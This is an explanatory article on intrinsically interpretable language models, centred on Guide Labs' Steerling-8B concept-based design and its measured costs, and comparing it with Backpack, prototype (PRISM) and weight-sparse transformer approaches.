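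*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no remainder, in which everything had to pass through a named or an unnamed concept. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it, and Guide Labs kept the remainder.

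### Making a missing word familiar

Most language models learn by predicting the next word, so they never learn what a blank in the middle of a prompt means. This is why methods that delete words can produce misleading results. Steerling is a diffusion language model. During training, a special marker replaces random words and the model tries to restore them. Hiding "never" in "I never missed a payment" therefore gives Steerling a familiar kind of input.

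However, the marker indicates that a word is there and hides only which one, so Steerling may predict that the hidden word is "never". The comparison then measures how much the actual word adds to that prediction, which may differ from the effect of leaving the word out.

Steerling's standard attributions also use integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from the marker's embedding to the word's. Training covers both ends of this path, but the points between them don't correspond to any word or to the marker. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients still apply. Hiding the word and rerunning the model is slower but avoids both problems.

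### Where the concept names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for training a general language model, so Guide Labs had other models create one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining clusters, and further rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.

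A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. A language model rated these labels on unseen passages, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. Steerling's named concepts therefore start from imperfect labels produced by other black-box models.

Guide Labs also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages labelled with the concept. The annotators said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for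 the names of related but wrong concepts.

This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, at least for the concepts tested. But the annotators judged word lists, not Steerling's activations, so the study can't show whether the concept "late payments" becomes active when a letter mentions a late payment.

Two other checks come closer. In one, a language model rated how well a sample of the names matched the output words that each concept's direction promotes, and gave the final model 3.81 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, also reports that the model scores 96.2% at detecting named concepts in new text, where 50% is chance. Neither check measures what else a concept's activation encodes, so a concept could do well on both and still leak. Rounding the activations to yes or no, as researchers have done with image models, would be a more direct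 test.

### How much goes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs measures coverage as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|),

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to a word's score. In the example, this is (3.6 + 0.8) / 5 = 88%. Steerling's actual average was 87.6% before it learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards.

These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction people can read. If the named concept had contributed 0.4 points and the unnamed one 4.0, coverage would still be 88%. This is a serious possibility because the training objective rewards the unnamed concepts for reproducing whatever the named concepts leave out of h. The unnamed concepts could therefore bring coverage close to 100% even if the named ones contributed little.

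The release announcement has the same limitation. It reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, but this test kept both the named and the unnamed concepts. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone.

Some of the unnamed concepts are readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them afterwards from the output words they promote. One promotes British spellings, and another promotes words for "you" in six languages. The unnamed concepts were less coherent on average than the concepts with labels, on a measure calculated from the model's own numbers. The names given to them afterwards are guesses, like those of sparse autoencoder features.

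Even the readable part can be long, since the final model uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each word it predicts. The two groups also came to overlap more during instruction training, when the measure of their statistical dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86. This overlap makes it more arbitrary to credit one group instead of the other.

The final sum reveals little about the layers before it, as an early failure showed. To make Steerling write about a concept, developers add the concept's direction to h in several earlier layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts, apparently less common ones, never became active, however strongly the developers added their directions. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the rating for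 text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

### What does interpretability cost?

The concept module accounts for only 4% of Steerling's parameters. The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of ordinary models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

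| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scored roughly 10% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below afterwards. Neither figure isolates the effect of interpretability, because the models also differ in their data and amount of training. Some of Steerling's weakness came from a mistake in how Guide Labs hid words during training. The typical share of hidden words rose to 80% late in the main run, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell about a quarter below its best. Further training with a more even mix of shares raised the score above that previous best.

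The scaling experiments are a fairer test. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module, using both next-word prediction and diffusion. For each amount of computation C, it estimated the lowest achievable error and fitted the formula

error = a × Cᵇ.

Doubling the computation reduced the error of next-word models by 4.1% without concepts (b = −0.060) and by 4.7% with them (b = −0.070). For diffusion models, the reductions were 3.6% and 4.9%. If the penalty for interpretability grew with scale, the concept models should have improved more slowly. Their faster improvement is probably an artefact, because the module made up 89% of the smallest model and made the small models perform worse. Guide Labs concludes that the penalty is a small, fixed offset.

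The evidence for larger models is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the largest listed budget is only 17 times the smallest for ordinary models and 31 times the smallest for concept models. Steerling used almost 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments. Its error was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 that Guide Labs had extrapolated from the small models. This shows that the concept design scales predictably, but measuring how much the design increases error at this size would require comparing Steerling with an ordinary model trained in the same way on the same data.

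### Word senses and prototypes

Steerling is one of several designs that make part of a language model readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs and counts one as intrinsically interpretable if changing its readable parts directly changes the output. The survey also includes models in which some information bypasses the readable parts, but acknowledges that these models trade some fidelity for better performance.

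Backpack language models, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2023, give each word in the vocabulary several fixed lists of numbers called sense vectors. "Missed", for example, might have one for failing to do something and another for longing. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

output = Σ weight × sense vector.

The weights depend on the context but can't be negative, so a sense vector always pushes the prediction towards the same words. People can therefore study it once and reuse what they learn. But an opaque network computes the weights. In "I never missed a payment", a reader could see how much weight each sense of "missed" received but not how "never" affected those weights.

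Prototype language models use groups of training examples instead. The PRISM models that Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe compare h with a set of learned prototypes, keep the few most similar, and split h into

h = Σ similarity × prototype + remainder.

Each prototype therefore adds a known amount to the score of every possible next word. Training keeps the prototypes close to the values of h that real text produces, so a developer can look up the passages whose values of h are near each prototype. The prototypes are centres of clusters and need not match any single example, unlike those in ProtoPNet. After training, a language model names each prototype.

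The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters. On average, the models outperformed ordinary models with matching designs or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. The prototypes also made estimating which training examples had influenced an output about 500 times faster, using the same memory. Two of the four researchers work at Guide Labs and the work began during an internship there, so the results are not independent support for the company's approach. As in Steerling, the split is exact whatever the prototypes mean, and an opaque remainder also contributes to the output.

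These designs make the last step of a language model readable, but most of the network that computes the readable values is as opaque as before. Steerling might show that "late payments" was active at 0.9 and added 3.6 points to "refuse", but not why its 32 layers produced that activation for a letter containing the sentence "I never missed a payment". Attributing the activation to individual words would help a developer find the cause, though this again requires a method such as integrated gradients.

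### Making the network itself readable

Weight-sparse transformers address the earlier layers directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

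They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit had 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. A later layer used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but disabling the circuit severely damaged performance.

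The researchers used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this signal, and the model did fail on long lists. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

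The work is slow, though. Each circuit took about a day, and the researchers fully examined only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. Some components also had other meanings outside the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This could eventually reduce the need to study each task separately.

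Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". As an alternative, they have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary models, with added layers that translate between the two. The sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, but people would have to check that the two compute in the same way.

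Steerling is far larger, but it is still much less capable than the best ordinary models. Before instruction training, it solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. The strongest models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A lender that wants one of these stronger models to read its letters therefore has to accept a black box.
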